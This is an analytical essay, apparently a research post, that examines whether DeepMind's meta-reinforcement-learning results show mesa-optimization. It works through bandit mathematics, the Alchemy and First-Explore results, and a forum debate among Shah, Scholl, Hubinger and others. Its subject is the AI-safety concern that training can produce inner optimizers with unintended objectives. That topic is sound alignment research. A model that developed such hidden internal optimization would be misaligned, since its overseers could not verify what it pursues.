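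The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's August 2019 newsletter suggested that spontaneous meta-learning was a case of mesa-optimization. A forum reader asked why, pointing out that Ortega and colleagues had shown that one data source can be equivalent to many but had not discussed whether the trained model performs any search. The respondent conceded this about the proof but maintained that the broader point was that a model can learn a learning algorithm even when nobody has given it a meta-learning task, and that a learning algorithm is a type of search or optimization algorithm.

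The claim that learning is a type of search is doubtful. Ortega and colleagues also trained a small LSTM to predict flips of coins with unknown biases. When they plotted its memory states, the plot closely resembled a chart of how many heads and tails had come up so far. An ideal predictor needs only those two counts. After three heads and one tail, if every bias was equally likely at the outset, the probability of another head is (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or about 67%. A system that computes this is learning about the coin without comparing candidate actions or plans, so it does not search in the narrow sense.

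Gwern Branwen's examples were Dactyl and GPT-3. Dactyl was a robotic hand that OpenAI trained in simulation, varying friction, object size and other physical properties so that the hand's skills would carry over to the real world. In 2019 OpenAI reported that the network controlling the hand got faster over the course of a run, and that when researchers wiped its memory partway through, it slowed down and then recovered. Because the variation was meant to make the hand robust, Dactyl is a better example of an unplanned inner learner than the 2016 bandits. But simulations with different physics are also a family of related tasks, and a network that could identify the physics would have earned more reward.

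GPT-3, a language model that can pick up some tasks from examples in its input, differs more from the original setup because it was trained to predict text, without reinforcement learning. Together with the older work on supervised learning, it suggests that reinforcement learning is not necessary. The cases all involve a memory and training in which using recent information improves the score. Many projects that do not aim to produce meta-learning have both.

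### Programmed and discovered learners

Inner learners might be common but matter little if the learning algorithms that people write are better. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, doubted that training would produce competitive optimizers that no one had programmed. He developed this view in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system with abilities as broad as a person's.

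Byrnes distinguished an inner algorithm, which does the task, from an outer algorithm, which edits the inner one. In a program that learns to play Pac-Man, the inner algorithm turns pixels into moves, and the outer algorithm does the learning. In evolution, natural selection was the outer algorithm, but the inner algorithm it produced, the brain, also does a great deal of learning. Someone who uses evolution as a guide to AI will therefore expect an automated search to find a powerful learning algorithm that no person designed.

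Byrnes expected people to write that algorithm directly. An AGI has to be able to learn, he argued, since it should understand a subject better after reading a book about it. People had invented, understood and programmed every well-known learning algorithm, and none had come from an automated search through possible algorithms, so he presumed that AGI would arrive the same way. One commenter replied that Byrnes had ignored the research on automated search and the argument that general methods with more computing power tend to overtake human design.

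The meta-RL networks are a partial exception to Byrnes's record. Training produced their inner learners, which matched or beat some respected hand-designed methods on small bandit problems. But each learner was specialized for a narrow family of tasks, and the shortfall on Duan and colleagues' largest bandit problem suggests that they could not replace programmed algorithms on harder problems.

A stronger exception appeared in *Nature* in 2025, when Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that an automated search had discovered a reinforcement-learning algorithm. They trained a population of agents in many environments and used the agents' experience to improve their learning rule. The resulting rule outperformed all existing rules on a standard set of Atari video games and beat several leading algorithms on tests not used in its discovery. Unlike the inner learner of 2018, which exists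 only in one network's activations, this rule changes weights, so researchers can use it to train new networks.

The historical record that Byrnes relied on no longer holds, because Oh and colleagues have shown that an automated search can find a learning algorithm that beats the ones people have written. But they built the search to find one, so their success is weak evidence about whether competitive learners arise when nobody is trying to produce them. Language models that learn from their input are a better test of that part of his doubt.

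## Was the result predictable, and should it have changed anyone's mind?

In the comments on *matt botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, Shah called the DeepMind finding "extremely basic RL theory". A network that trains on bandit problems will learn to explore first and then settle on the better arm, he argued, because it has to look at what happens in order to know what to do. When Scholl tried to summarize the objection, Shah offered his own list of five claims, which amount to the following:

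1. The best policy for the paper's bandit problems keeps track of past rewards and bases later choices on them.
2. It should not surprise anyone when a reinforcement-learning algorithm finds a near-optimal policy for the problem it trains on.
3. The paper's results should therefore not surprise anyone.
4. Nobody should therefore change their beliefs because of the paper.
5. Claims 1 and 2 require only basic knowledge of reinforcement learning.

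Claim 1 is mathematics, and anyone can check it with a small example. Claim 2 concerns how well training works in practice. Shah said the second claim had many caveats but did not list them because he thought they mattered little here.

### Why the best policy has to learn

A policy without memory responds only to what it observes now, which is enough in noughts and crosses. Memory is useful when two conditions hold: the best action differs between situations that currently look the same, and earlier observations help tell those situations apart. Guessing the flips of a fair coin meets the first condition, since heads and tails call for different guesses, but not the second, because earlier flips don't help predict the next one. Shah's short version of the theory, that a policy needs to depend on history under partial observability, omits these conditions, but bandit problems satisfy both.

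Duan and colleagues had made much the same argument in 2016, when they wrote that the agent "is forced to integrate all the information it has received".

One of the bandits that Wang and colleagues used in 2016 is simple enough to solve by hand. One arm pays 75% of the time and the other pays 25% of the time. Each arm is equally likely to be the good one, and the player does not know which it is. Suppose a player without memory pulls the left arm with some fixed probability q. Averaged over the two possible cases, the expected reward per pull is

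½ × [0.75q + 0.25(1 − q)] + ½ × [0.25q + 0.75(1 − q)] = 0.5

The q cancels out, so no policy without memory can do better than 0.5.

Now suppose the player remembers the first outcome, and stays with the same arm after a reward but switches after a failure. If the first arm was the good one, it pays 75% of the time and the player stays. If it was the bad one, it fails 75% of the time and the player switches. Either way, the second pull is on the good arm with a probability of 75%, and its expected reward is

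0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625

To find the best policy for later pulls, consider how much each outcome reveals. A reward from the left arm has a probability of 0.75 if left is the good arm and 0.25 if it is not, so it multiplies the odds in favour of left by 3. A failure on the right arm has the same two probabilities, so it also multiplies the odds by 3. A failure on the left or a reward on the right divides them by 3. In logarithms, each outcome adds or subtracts ln 3, or about 1.1. If L outcomes have favoured the left arm and R have favoured the right, then

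log-odds that left is the good arm = (L − R) × ln 3

After five outcomes, four of which favour left, L − R is 3 and the odds are 27 to 1, a probability of about 96%.

Both arms are equally informative here, so the player never has to give up reward for information. The best policy is to pull left if L is larger, right if R is larger, and either if they are equal. The optimal "learning algorithm" is therefore a running count. The one-unit network in the two-button example would implement it exactly if its weight were 1 instead of 0.8, because h would then equal L − R.

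| Outcomes seen so far | Chance that the next pull is on the good arm | Expected reward from that pull |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.500 |
| 1 or 2 | 75% | 0.625 |
| 3 or 4 | 84% | 0.672 |
| 5 or 6 | 90% | 0.698 |
| 7 or 8 | 93% | 0.715 |
| 9 | 95% | 0.726 |

A second outcome doesn't improve the player's choice on average, because it either agrees with the first or produces a tie. The same is true of the fourth, sixth and eighth. Over ten pulls, a player who follows the running count gets a total reward of about 6.6, compared with 5 for a player without memory and 7.5 for one who knows the good arm from the start. Over 100 pulls, the figures are about 74, 50 and 75. A network with frozen weights that gets close to 74 must be using its history, and a reader could have worked that out before anyone trained a network.

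Betting by the same count is also the best policy when the arms pay 90% and 10% of the time, or 60% and 40%. Each outcome then shifts the log-odds by a different amount (ln 9 or ln 1.5), but the sign of L − R still identifies the better bet. This helps explain a 2016 result from Wang and colleagues, in which networks trained on the 75/25 arms did about as well on the 60/40 arms as networks trained on the 60/40 arms themselves. Wang and colleagues took this as evidence of some generalization beyond the training tasks, but a less impressive explanation may be that the two tasks have the same solution.

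Bandits with independent arms, like those that open the 2018 paper, need a more complicated policy. The player has to track each arm's rewards and failures separately, consider how many pulls remain, and sometimes choose the arm that currently looks worse. That policy also depends on history, so claim 1 holds for both kinds of bandit.

Shah thought the word "learning" had made an ordinary fact look remarkable. AI researchers have long called methods for solving bandit problems learning algorithms, so a network that solves one seems to have acquired a learning algorithm. In other settings, Shah said, people call the same thing adaptation. Few would say that a poker program had acquired a second learning algorithm because it folds more often against an opponent who has been betting heavily, although its choices depend on history in the same sense.

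Gwern Branwen pointed to an older version of the idea in a 2002 work by Duff. Duff had said that searching for the best policy in these problems amounts to "compiling" an optimal learning strategy, which one can then load into an agent. In this account, the hard work happens in advance, and the agent only has to run the resulting program.

### Does training find the best policy?

Claim 2 relies on the principle that one can predict what a reinforcement-learning algorithm will produce by working out the best policy and expecting something similar. Shah compared this principle to knowing which way to turn a screw, which is so familiar that a handyman might forget to mention it. The principle is less dependable than the mathematics of claim 1. The task determines the best policy, but whether training reaches it also depends on the network and the training algorithm.

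On small problems the principle works well. With 10 arms and 100 pulls, the network of Duan and colleagues earned an average of 83.5, while their approximation of the Gittins index method earned 82.8. They also tested networks on randomly generated problems with ten states and five actions, where each action affects which state comes next. With ten episodes to learn a new problem, the network earned 156 and the best hand-designed method earned 150. With 100 episodes, however, the network earned less than the best hand-designed method, 1,914 against 1,974. Duan and colleagues suggested that the outer learner's job gets harder as the period of play gets longer.

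Rabinowitz's *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'* (2019) provides evidence that the resemblance goes beyond total scores. It compares how different systems improve as they learn. Ordinary deep-learning systems pick up the parts of a task's structure in stages, but meta-trained LSTM networks picked up almost all of the structure at once, as one would expect from ideal Bayesian inference. *Meta-learned models of cognition*, a later paper that Botvinick and Wang co-wrote, treats it as a known result that meta-learning can produce Bayes-optimal learning algorithms.

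However, a commenter called Pongo questioned claim 2 by raising inductive bias, the tendency of a training method to reach some solutions rather than others. In the 2016 bandit tasks, for example, networks trained on the 60/40 arms did relatively poorly on the 75/25 and 90/10 arms. Following the running count would have been optimal on all of them, so these networks must have learned something else. The Harlow task gives a clearer example, since fewer than a third of the trained networks in the 2018 paper reached top performance.

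Six months after the debate, several of the same DeepMind researchers reported a much larger failure. *Alchemy* (Wang, King and colleagues, 2021) introduced a video game in which the player uses potions to turn stones into more valuable ones. Each episode has its own hidden "chemistry", which determines what the potions do and how much each kind of stone is worth. There are 167,424 possible chemistries, but some rules hold in all of them. For example, the red and green potions always have opposite effects, so a player who has tested one knows what the other does.

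An episode lasts for ten trials, which gives a player time to experiment and then profit from the results. The researchers tested two powerful agents and compared them with programs written by hand:

| Player | Average score per episode |
|---|---|
| First agent (IMPALA) | 140 |
| Second agent (VMPO) | 156 |
| VMPO on a version without graphics or movement | 155 |
| Program that applies potions at random until a stone reaches its top value | 146 |
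| Ideal observer, which reasons about every possible chemistry | 284 |

The VMPO agent had everything that the 2018 model had: a memory, training by reinforcement learning on a family of related tasks, and its last action and reward as inputs. But it scored little better than the program that used potions at random. It got almost the same score on the version without graphics, so the difficulty was not in seeing or moving. Wang and colleagues called this a "frank and specific failure of meta-learning", but wrote in the same paper that such methods can reach Bayes-optimal policies "in the limit of training". Both can be true, because an agent may be far from that limit after a practical amount of training. *A model-based approach to meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that an agent that plans ahead as it plays did significantly better on the version without graphics, but the agent's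 designers built the planning in.

More training does not always help either. Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, identified a trap that can catch meta-RL even on bandits. Consider a simplified case with ten pulls and two arms. The first arm always pays 0.6. In half of the episodes the second arm always pays 1, and in the other half it always pays 0. A player who only pulls the first arm earns 6. A player who tries the second arm once and then uses whichever arm is better earns 7.7 on average:

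0.5 + 9 × (½ × 1 + ½ × 0.6) = 7.7

At the start of training, though, a network cannot yet use what it discovers. Each pull of the second arm earns 0.5 on average instead of 0.6, so exploring lowers its total reward. The outer learner therefore trains the network to explore less, and the network never gets the experience it needs to learn to benefit from exploring.

Norman and Clune tested this on a bandit in which the first arm always gave more reward than the average arm but less than the best one. The RL² method of Duan and colleagues earned about 56, while Thompson sampling earned 123. Norman and Clune avoided the problem by training one policy only to explore and another only to exploit, then combining them, and this method earned 128. In two of their three test settings, they also tried a version in which exploring did not reduce early reward, and the older methods did significantly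 better there.

Some networks avoid the trap. In the eleven-armed bandit from 2016, Wang and colleagues' network learned to make a low-reward first pull for the information it gave. But someone relying on claim 2 alone would have expected success in both cases. The claim is reasonable for the two-armed bandits Shah was discussing, but too strong as a general rule about deep reinforcement learning.

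A network that does well on a bandit with its weights frozen must, mathematically, be adapting to what it observes. But whether training will produce such a network is an empirical question, and the answer has varied from task to task.

### Why were the researchers surprised?

The result surprised the researchers who found it, which is odd if it was so predictable. Botvinick had described the group's first realization as "almost magical". Shah initially guessed that the researchers might not have been very familiar with AI, since theirs was a neuroscience paper. Scholl looked them up and found this implausible. Most were neuroscientists by training, but a few had computer science degrees, and all but one had co-authored earlier papers on machine learning.

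Shah replied that he was confused by this too and had no likely explanation. He agreed that it was evidence against his claim that the result would be obvious to reinforcement-learning researchers. He also noted that Duan and colleagues had written as if they had worked out how to make a method succeed, not as if the result had surprised them. The DeepMind paper did present its findings as new to neuroscientists, who may well have found them surprising.

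The 2016 paper by Wang and colleagues partly supports this reading. They wrote that they had anticipated one-trial learning in the Harlow task, and that performance fell to chance "as expected" when they removed the reward input. They called the two-step task result "surprising" in light of the standard interpretation in neuroscience, because a model-free training algorithm had produced behaviour that looked model-based.

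Shah's principle also predicts that behaviour. A reward in room 2 multiplies by 9 the odds that room 2 is the good one, whichever door the player used, so the best next move is the model-based one. That behaviour is surprising only to someone who expects a trained network to behave like the algorithm that trained it rather than like the best policy for the task.

The principle also covers the volatile bandit, in which the network adapted faster when payoffs changed often. Neuroscientists had already shown with a Bayesian model that this was the best strategy. The principle does not cover what Wang and colleagues found inside the network in 2018, such as the share of units that tracked volatility. The best policy for a task determines which choices a network should make, but many arrangements of units could produce those choices.

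Shah's concession mainly affects claim 5. A short argument can still be hard to think of, and the reaction of experienced researchers suggests that this one was less obvious than Shah had assumed, though that does not make it wrong.

### What can a predictable result prove?

The move from "this should not surprise anyone" to "nobody should change their beliefs" depends on a rule from probability theory. The effect of a result on a hypothesis depends on how much more likely the result is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false:

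odds after = odds before × P(result if the hypothesis is true) / P(result if it is false)

The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. When it equals 1, the result leaves the odds where they were, however striking it looks.

Two readers might both start by giving a 20% chance to the hypothesis that training commonly produces networks that search internally. The first knows the theory and thinks a network will adapt with frozen weights 95% of the time, whether or not the hypothesis is true. The likelihood ratio is 1, so this reader stays at 20%. The second has never thought about policies with memory, and guesses that the result has an 80% chance if the hypothesis is true and a 20% chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 4, so this reader's odds rise from 1:4 to 1:1, a probability of 50%.

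The second reader did the arithmetic correctly but started from a bad estimate. A network that only keeps a running count will also adapt with its weights frozen, so the result is likely even if internal search is rare. On learning this, the second reader should go back to about 20%. Shah made this point when he said the paper should be approximately zero evidence that a network's weights encode a search algorithm. He also argued that the paper was no more informative if "mesa-optimization" meant only learning without changes to the weights, since any intelligent system would have to do that.

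A commenter called atlas replied that people who had not known the theory could rightly update on the result, and Shah accepted this. The reply is correct about some beliefs, such as the view that learning always requires changes to the weights. Anyone who held that view had good reason to abandon it after reading about the DeepMind experiments, and to adopt the opinion about learning in activations that people who knew the theory already held. But the reply does not justify the larger step from learning in activations to internal search.

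Shah complained that the forum had changed its views a great deal because of data that anyone with a basic knowledge of reinforcement learning would have thought likely. He asked readers to imagine a post in which someone puts a hand in boiling water and concludes that boiling water is dangerous. If it became the forum's most popular post ever and later posts cited it as evidence, he suggested, the right response would not be to regret having failed to mention the danger.

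The comparison with boiling water is a little unfair, because the later failures show that training a good inner learner can go wrong. Even a reader who knew the theory could therefore learn from the 2016 and 2018 papers that reinforcement learning could reach these policies with the networks and computing power of the time. That is relevant to how easily training can produce inner learners, but it does not help distinguish a network that searches from one that counts.

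### How the forum responded

Shah was at least as troubled by the curation and record karma of Scholl's notes as by their content. He wrote that he was disappointed to have to be the one to point out the argument from reinforcement-learning theory, and that it was no surprise machine-learning researchers ignored the community if this was its level of understanding. He guessed that many readers had not checked the details, and that those who had did not know enough to see that the result was expected.

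Before Shah objected, a commenter named Nevan had already pointed out that the paper was not much evidence of search inside the network, and Shah edited his comment to credit Nevan. One reader also doubted that the karma record meant much. Votes count for more as the voter's karma grows, so newer posts tend to score higher, and the gap between Scholl's notes and four other posts with more than 50 points was basically noise. Shah agreed that the better question was whether the post belonged in that group, but he still thought the episode should noticeably lower his opinion of the forum's judgement.

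Another commenter, Vaniver, was less troubled. Vaniver argued that many machine learning experts have hardly touched reinforcement learning, so it was unreasonable to expect readers to know the theory or to have connected it to everything else they knew. Vaniver added that people who want to see their opinions in a public forum often have to post them themselves. Shah answered that he was bothered by readers treating an expected result as important evidence, not by explanations for beginners.

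Some people who could have objected earlier did not. When Shah first saw the post, he assumed it was a typical case of someone interpreting an optimal policy as learning, and did not click on it. Hubinger had read it and privately told another forum member, Adam Shimi, that none of it was new and that it was not evidence about the internal structure of models, and therefore not really evidence about mesa-optimization. He upvoted it anyway and left no comment, partly because he felt he had nothing to add to what he had said before and did not think regularly repeating himself in comments was a good use of limited time. Shah called Hubinger's reasons sensible but disliked that the incentives worked against intellectual progress.

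Hubinger's vote shows why karma is a poor measure of what a forum believes. Readers could not tell from the score that it included an upvote from someone who rejected the post's main inference. Raemon, the moderator who had curated the notes, later wished for a way to express more specific reactions, and thought the right one here might have been "this post seems confused" rather than simple disagreement.

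Pongo thought it was good for people to report when researchers at DeepMind or OpenAI said something that sounded a lot like finding mesa-optimization, and worried that Shah's comment might have a chilling effect. Pongo also agreed with part of Shah's complaint, and hoped the forum would become as sceptical of researchers' claims that supported the case for AI risk as of those that undermined it. Another commenter replied that some chilling effects are desirable, because people should push back on inaccurate or overconfident claims. Shah apologized to Scholl for being confrontational.

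At least two people publicly revised their views. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who works on AI forecasting and safety, had initially called learning with frozen weights "crazy" and a big deal, because he saw it as evidence that mesa-optimization was likely and hard to avoid. After reading Shah's comment, he added that he was less sure. He guessed that the result was evidence for people who had not understood the theory well enough to predict it. He said he might have been one of them, although he thought he would have predicted it correctly if asked.

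Raemon amended the curation notice and became more agnostic about how important the post was. This was a change in trust more than a judgement on the argument, since Raemon had curated the post mostly on the judgement of two colleagues, and partly because there had been little disagreement. Demski also revised his follow-up post. Scholl kept his conclusion that the DeepMind account was "a relatively clear example of mesa-optimization", but added a note that Shah and Hubinger disagreed.

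## Does learning with frozen weights count as mesa-optimization?

In *matt botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, Scholl calls the DeepMind result a clear example of mesa-optimization. The argument seems to be that the trained network contains a learning algorithm and learning algorithms are optimizers, so training has produced an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues count ordinary training as an optimizer because it searches through possible weights, not because it learns. A running tally of rewards is a learning algorithm in the sense that bandit researchers use, but it does not search through anything. Whether DeepMind's network is a mesa-optimizer therefore depends on how it learns.

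### A simple rule or Bayesian inference?

Nevan Wichers objected that a very simple rule could produce the behaviour in the Harlow task. Nine times out of ten, the network might pick the image that had led to the highest reward in the last ten time steps, and otherwise pick at random. A network that followed this rule would improve with its weights frozen, but it would never consider possible actions and evaluate them with a utility function. Wichers also thought the reward input was less special than it looked, because the last reward is just another observation for the policy, and any agent in a partially observable environment has to act to find out what it cannot yet see.

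In the Harlow task, Wichers's rule is nearly optimal. After one outcome the player knows for certain which image is rewarded, so the best strategy is to keep choosing it. Wichers's rule would do so 95% of the time, because half of its random picks would land on the right image, and without the random picks it would be perfect. The network still has to recognise an unfamiliar picture when it reappears on the other side of the screen. That is a hard problem of perception and memory, but the decision itself is trivial.

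Gwern Branwen replied that researchers in this field usually claim more for their networks. Branwen said that a rule of playing the winner is suboptimal and would need only one neuron to track the winning arm. Based partly on the activity of many units, the researchers argue that the networks learn "amortized Bayesian inference".

Bayesian inference starts with a probability for each way the world might be and adjusts those probabilities as evidence comes in. For a bandit with two independent arms, a program could do this by brute force. It could list 100 possible payoff probabilities for each arm, which makes 10,000 pairs, and after every pull multiply the weight of each pair by the probability it gave to the outcome. An amortized system does most of the computation during training, over thousands of episodes, and the finished network goes directly from the outcomes so far to roughly the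 right answer. It only has to remember a "sufficient statistic", a summary of everything in the history that matters to the decision, such as the number of rewards and failures on each arm. Branwen noted that a fairly simple rule can then turn the summary into an action.

Branwen is right that playing the winner is a poor strategy when payoffs are noisy. On the bandit whose arms pay 75% and 25% of the time, a player who stays after a reward and switches after a failure earns about 62 over 100 pulls, while one who follows the running count earns about 74. Random picks would limit Wichers's rule to 72.5 even if it otherwise always chose the better arm. Removing those picks, counting failures as well as rewards, and extending the memory to the whole episode would turn the rule into the running count, which is the Bayes-optimal policy for this problem. A single unit can hold that count, so we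 can't use the number of neurons to distinguish a simple rule from Bayesian inference here.

Branwen's reply therefore answers the charge that the networks learned something crude, at least on noisy bandits, but it does not establish that they search. A network can update a summary and apply a rule to it without generating or comparing any plans. Amortization counts somewhat against search. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish between optimization during training, which can find well-tuned rules in advance, and optimization by the trained model as it runs. For many models of the time, they expected most of the optimization to happen in training, leaving a network of "highly-tuned heuristics rather than a mesa-optimizer". Amortized inference fits that description well. A network could have one of the Bayes-optimal learning algorithms that *Meta-learned models of cognition* describes and still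 not be a mesa-optimizer.

Hubinger and colleagues' definition of optimization requires more than a final comparison, though they do not specify how much more. A network that keeps a running count does make such a comparison when it picks the arm with the better record. But a network that labels photographs also makes one when it picks the label with the highest output, and Hubinger and colleagues say that such networks are not, in general, performing optimization.

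### What behaviour can reveal

Hubinger objected privately that the result was not evidence about the internal structure of models. His objection did not depend on which rule the network had learned. Shah made the same argument in the thread. A policy that performs well in its training environment might be searching, or it might have "memorized" what good behaviour is, and an observer cannot tell which from behaviour alone.

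Each pull on a two-armed bandit has four possible results, because the player chooses one of two arms and that arm either pays out or doesn't. A player with five pulls can therefore face 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 341 different histories when choosing an arm. A 341-entry table with one action for each history can reproduce the choices of any deterministic policy, including one that simulates every possible future before each pull. The table and the simulator behave identically, but Hubinger and colleagues say that a purely tabular model will never be a mesa-optimizer.

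Behaviour can still be evidence of how a network works if the task is large enough. With 100 pulls, about 4 × 10⁵⁹ possible histories can precede the last choice, so a 48-unit network that plays well cannot be storing a table. Hubinger and colleagues reasoned similarly that if ordinary training could make a simple agent good at chess, the agent would plausibly have to perform something like a tree search internally, assuming reasonable limits on computing power. Hubinger's objection is therefore too strong as a general principle, but it holds for bandits, because a running count is small enough for the network to store and is sufficient to play well without search.

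Shah also exaggerated slightly when he said that the DeepMind paper only discussed behaviour. The researchers had recorded the network's units and suppressed two that tracked volatility. The recordings showed what information the network held, and the suppression showed that it used the information about volatility, but neither showed the network comparing candidate actions or plans.

Scholl then learned that *Risks from Learned Optimization* discusses the two 2016 papers on meta-RL. Hubinger and colleagues write that this sort of research "seems the closest to producing mesa-optimizers of any existing machine learning research". Scholl asked how that fitted with Hubinger's view that the DeepMind result was no new evidence. He reasoned that if the closest existing example of a problem had turned up, it might well provide evidence about the problem's nature or likelihood.

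The two statements are compatible. The 2019 passage calls this research the closest available but does not say that it had produced a mesa-optimizer. It also attributes the central idea to Wang and colleagues, who "claim to have produced" a network with its own optimization procedure and argue that it must have one because it copes with varied tasks without retraining. Hubinger had also taken the 2016 results into account by 2019, and the 2018 paper used the same method, so he had no reason to change his mind again in 2020.

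Still, Scholl had some reason to be confused. The paper's footnote on Duan and colleagues says without any such qualification that recurrent networks can learn optimization algorithms. If "optimization algorithm" has the paper's strict meaning, the footnote claims more than the experiments showed. Hubinger and colleagues also admitted that there was "no general and precise definition of 'optimizer'" and that this, along with the difficulty of seeing inside neural networks, would make it hard to tell whether a given model was an optimizer. Partly for that reason, they gave theoretical arguments instead of examples.

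### Did the networks look ahead?

In his best replies, Scholl cited specific evidence of search: an experiment that seemed designed to detect planning and a network that could navigate mazes. He attributed both to the OpenAI team, which would have made them independent support for DeepMind's conclusions.

Scholl misattributed two of the three quoted passages. Only the one about structuring the agent as a recurrent network comes from Duan and colleagues. "A full-fledged reinforcement learning algorithm" and "look-ahead planning" come from the 2016 DeepMind paper by Wang and colleagues. Duan and colleagues tested bandits, small random decision problems and mazes, but not the two-step task. They said that their agent had learned a learning algorithm, which Shah never disputed. But the evidence for look-ahead came from the same DeepMind group whose result Scholl was trying to corroborate.

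The quotation also lacks its context. Wang and colleagues used "look-ahead planning" to explain what neuroscientists mean by a model-based system. They asked whether their network would produce behaviour "emulating" such a system, found that it did, and immediately warned that other interpretations were possible. They suspected that their network was model-free, so Scholl was citing the experiment for a conclusion they doubted.

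They had good reason for doubt because the latent-state agent of Akam and colleagues follows a fixed habit yet makes nearly the same choices as a planner. The same simulations show that it may also be hard to identify a strategy by its score. On the original version of the task, a model-based planner with its settings tuned for reward won on 55.7% of trials and a simple model-free learner on 55.8%. On a simplified version with clearer differences between the rooms, the figures were 64.9% and 59.4%. Training on a version like that rewards a network for learning something better than the simple model-free rule, but the fixed habit also outperforms that rule.

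*The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a later animal experiment that changed the task to block this shortcut, sometimes reversing which first choice usually led to which second state. An animal that had learned only "rewards on the left, so choose up" would then choose wrongly. The paper also notes that extensive training makes people's apparently model-based choices resistant to distraction, which normally disrupts planning, so people too may develop habits that closely resemble planning. Even reversals would not prove that a network was planning if it had trained on them. It could track which second state is good and which first choice currently tends to lead there, and learn one response for each of the four combinations.

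Scholl's second example was the maze-solving network of Duan and colleagues. He found it difficult to imagine how it could find the target quickly and reliably without doing something "reasonably describable as searching" for it. The network did search the maze by moving through it, but the definition of a mesa-optimizer concerns search among options inside the network, before it acts. Exploring a maze does not always require such internal search. A person without a map or plan can eventually pass through every corridor of a maze without loops by keeping one hand on the wall.

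In a maze example from Hubinger and colleagues, a model receives the whole maze as input and must output a path from start to finish. Listing every turn in a long maze takes a lot of space, while a general method for finding paths is short, so a training process that favours simple programs might find such a method even if it uses only one maze. The network of Duan and colleagues, by contrast, received only the view from its current position, so on its first attempt it had no known layout in which to plan a route.

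The return trip is a better place to look for planning, since by then the network has seen part of the maze. Duan and colleagues trained on small mazes with two attempts each, then also tested the network on larger mazes and with up to five attempts:

| Measure | Small mazes | Large mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the first attempt | 99.3% | 97.1% |
| Average successful route, first attempt | 52.4 steps | 180.1 steps |
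| Average successful route, second attempt | 39.1 steps | 151.8 steps |
| Average successful route, fifth attempt | 43.9 steps | 169.3 steps |
| Second route no longer than the first | 91.7% | 71.4% |

The network used information from its earlier attempts. It might have stored a rough map and worked out the shortest route, or it might have remembered the target's direction or the turns that had worked. Average route lengths cannot distinguish these possibilities. The lack of improvement after the second attempt does not rule out planning, because training never included a third attempt. A better test would be to open a shortcut and see whether the network took a route it had never used.

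Scholl's intuition does have some theory behind it. Hubinger and colleagues argued that varied tasks should favour models that search, and offered a simple calculation. Suppose a task comes in N versions, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training has P bits of optimization to spend, where one bit is enough to halve the set of policies under consideration. Building a model that can do x bits of its own optimization as it runs costs f(x) bits, and training has to divide the rest among the N versions. Each version then benefits from a total of

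(P − f(x)) / N + x

Training favours the value of x that makes this largest. Suppose P is 1,000 and f(x) is 20x. The total is then 1,000/N + x(1 − 20/N). With 10 versions, each bit of internal search lowers the total by 1, so the best model does none. With 100 versions, each bit raises it by 0.8, so the best model does as much as it can.

Hubinger and colleagues called this a toy model. Its most important assumption is that no simple rule covers the whole range of tasks, since otherwise variety does not favour search. That assumption fails for the tasks in dispute. A bandit can have endlessly many payoff probabilities, but one method of tracking payoffs works for all of them. The 1,000 training mazes of Duan and colleagues had different layouts, but a single method of exploring could work in every one.

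Harder tasks might lead a network to learn planning. Wang and colleagues cited 2007 work by Ilin and colleagues in which recurrent networks trained on random mazes learned to approximate dynamic programming, which calculates each position's value from the values of the positions it leads to. Wang's group expected meta-RL on varied but structured tasks to produce something in "a grey area between model-free and model-based RL". The DeepMind group's best evidence is the planning test in the 2018 supplement, which had too many reward layouts for the network to have succeeded by using a stored table. But the map stayed the same, so training could have built shortcuts for that map into the weights.

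### Shah's dilemma

Scholl said he had become very confused about how people use the word "search" and joked that he was a "search panpsychist", because he had begun to see search everywhere, as panpsychists see mind everywhere. He wrote that many interesting phenomena look like piles of thermostats from the wrong angle, and he worried that the usual view was too narrow. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay by Branwen, uses a similarly broad view to describe markets, firms, evolution and multicellular life as optimization on several nested levels.

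Shah was sympathetic to some of this. When he first read *Risks from Learned Optimization*, he had taken search to be an illustration that stood for learning in general, and he had since found that people disagreed about how closely to tie mesa-optimization to it. But he argued that Scholl's conclusion failed whichever meaning one chose:

- If a mesa-optimizer has to run a search algorithm, the DeepMind result is about zero evidence.
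- If learning without changes to the weights is enough, any generally intelligent policy is a mesa-optimizer by definition, because general intelligence includes the ability to learn quickly. The chance that deep reinforcement learning will produce a mesa-optimizer on the way to such a policy is then about 1, and no experiment can raise it much.

If a reader is already 99% sure of a claim under the broad meaning, evidence that is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false raises the odds from 99:1 to 396:1. The reader's confidence rises from 99% to about 99.7%.

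Shah's argument about the broad meaning covers only generally intelligent systems, and it assumes that the intelligence lies in the policy. A system that kept changing its weights while in use might learn quickly without much learning in its activations, which is closer to the future Byrnes expected. The argument also leaves open which less capable systems have inner learners. The definition did not guarantee that 48 units and a few tens of thousands of episodes would be enough to produce one, and the later failure on *Alchemy* showed that more powerful agents can lack a good one. Still, Scholl had claimed that the pull toward mesa-optimization was strong, and on the broad meaning that is close to saying intelligent systems will be able to learn.

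A definition between the two, based on task learning, might avoid the dilemma. In the thread, Vaniver distinguished task location, in which a system recognises which already mastered task it faces, from task learning, in which it acquires a new ability while running. The distinction matters for safety because developers may rely on a system being unable to do something, and a system that can learn new tasks might gain that ability after testing. The definition is not trivial, because some competent policies do not do task learning. Researchers can also look for behavioural evidence of task learning by trying a network on tasks unlike those it trained on.

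By this standard, the DeepMind networks were mostly locating tasks rather than learning them. They had trained on the full range of payoff probabilities and only had to find out which ones they faced. Those trained on linked arms did worse on independent arms, the opposite of what one would hope for from a general learner. The Harlow networks coped with new images, but the images always filled the same two roles. Shah accepted task learning as a reasonable meaning of mesa-optimization, but said the paper provided about zero evidence for that too.

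Vaniver doubted that the line was sharp, because a network may do well in situations that lie between those it has seen, and people might relabel any ability they understand as mere location. Location can also be unsafe, since developers who misunderstand how a system generalises may underestimate what it can already do. Vaniver similarly argued that a network without search might approximate it closely enough to be just as capable. Simple linear estimates can approximate the solutions to many problems that calculus solves exactly, so a system that cannot do calculus may still give very good answers.

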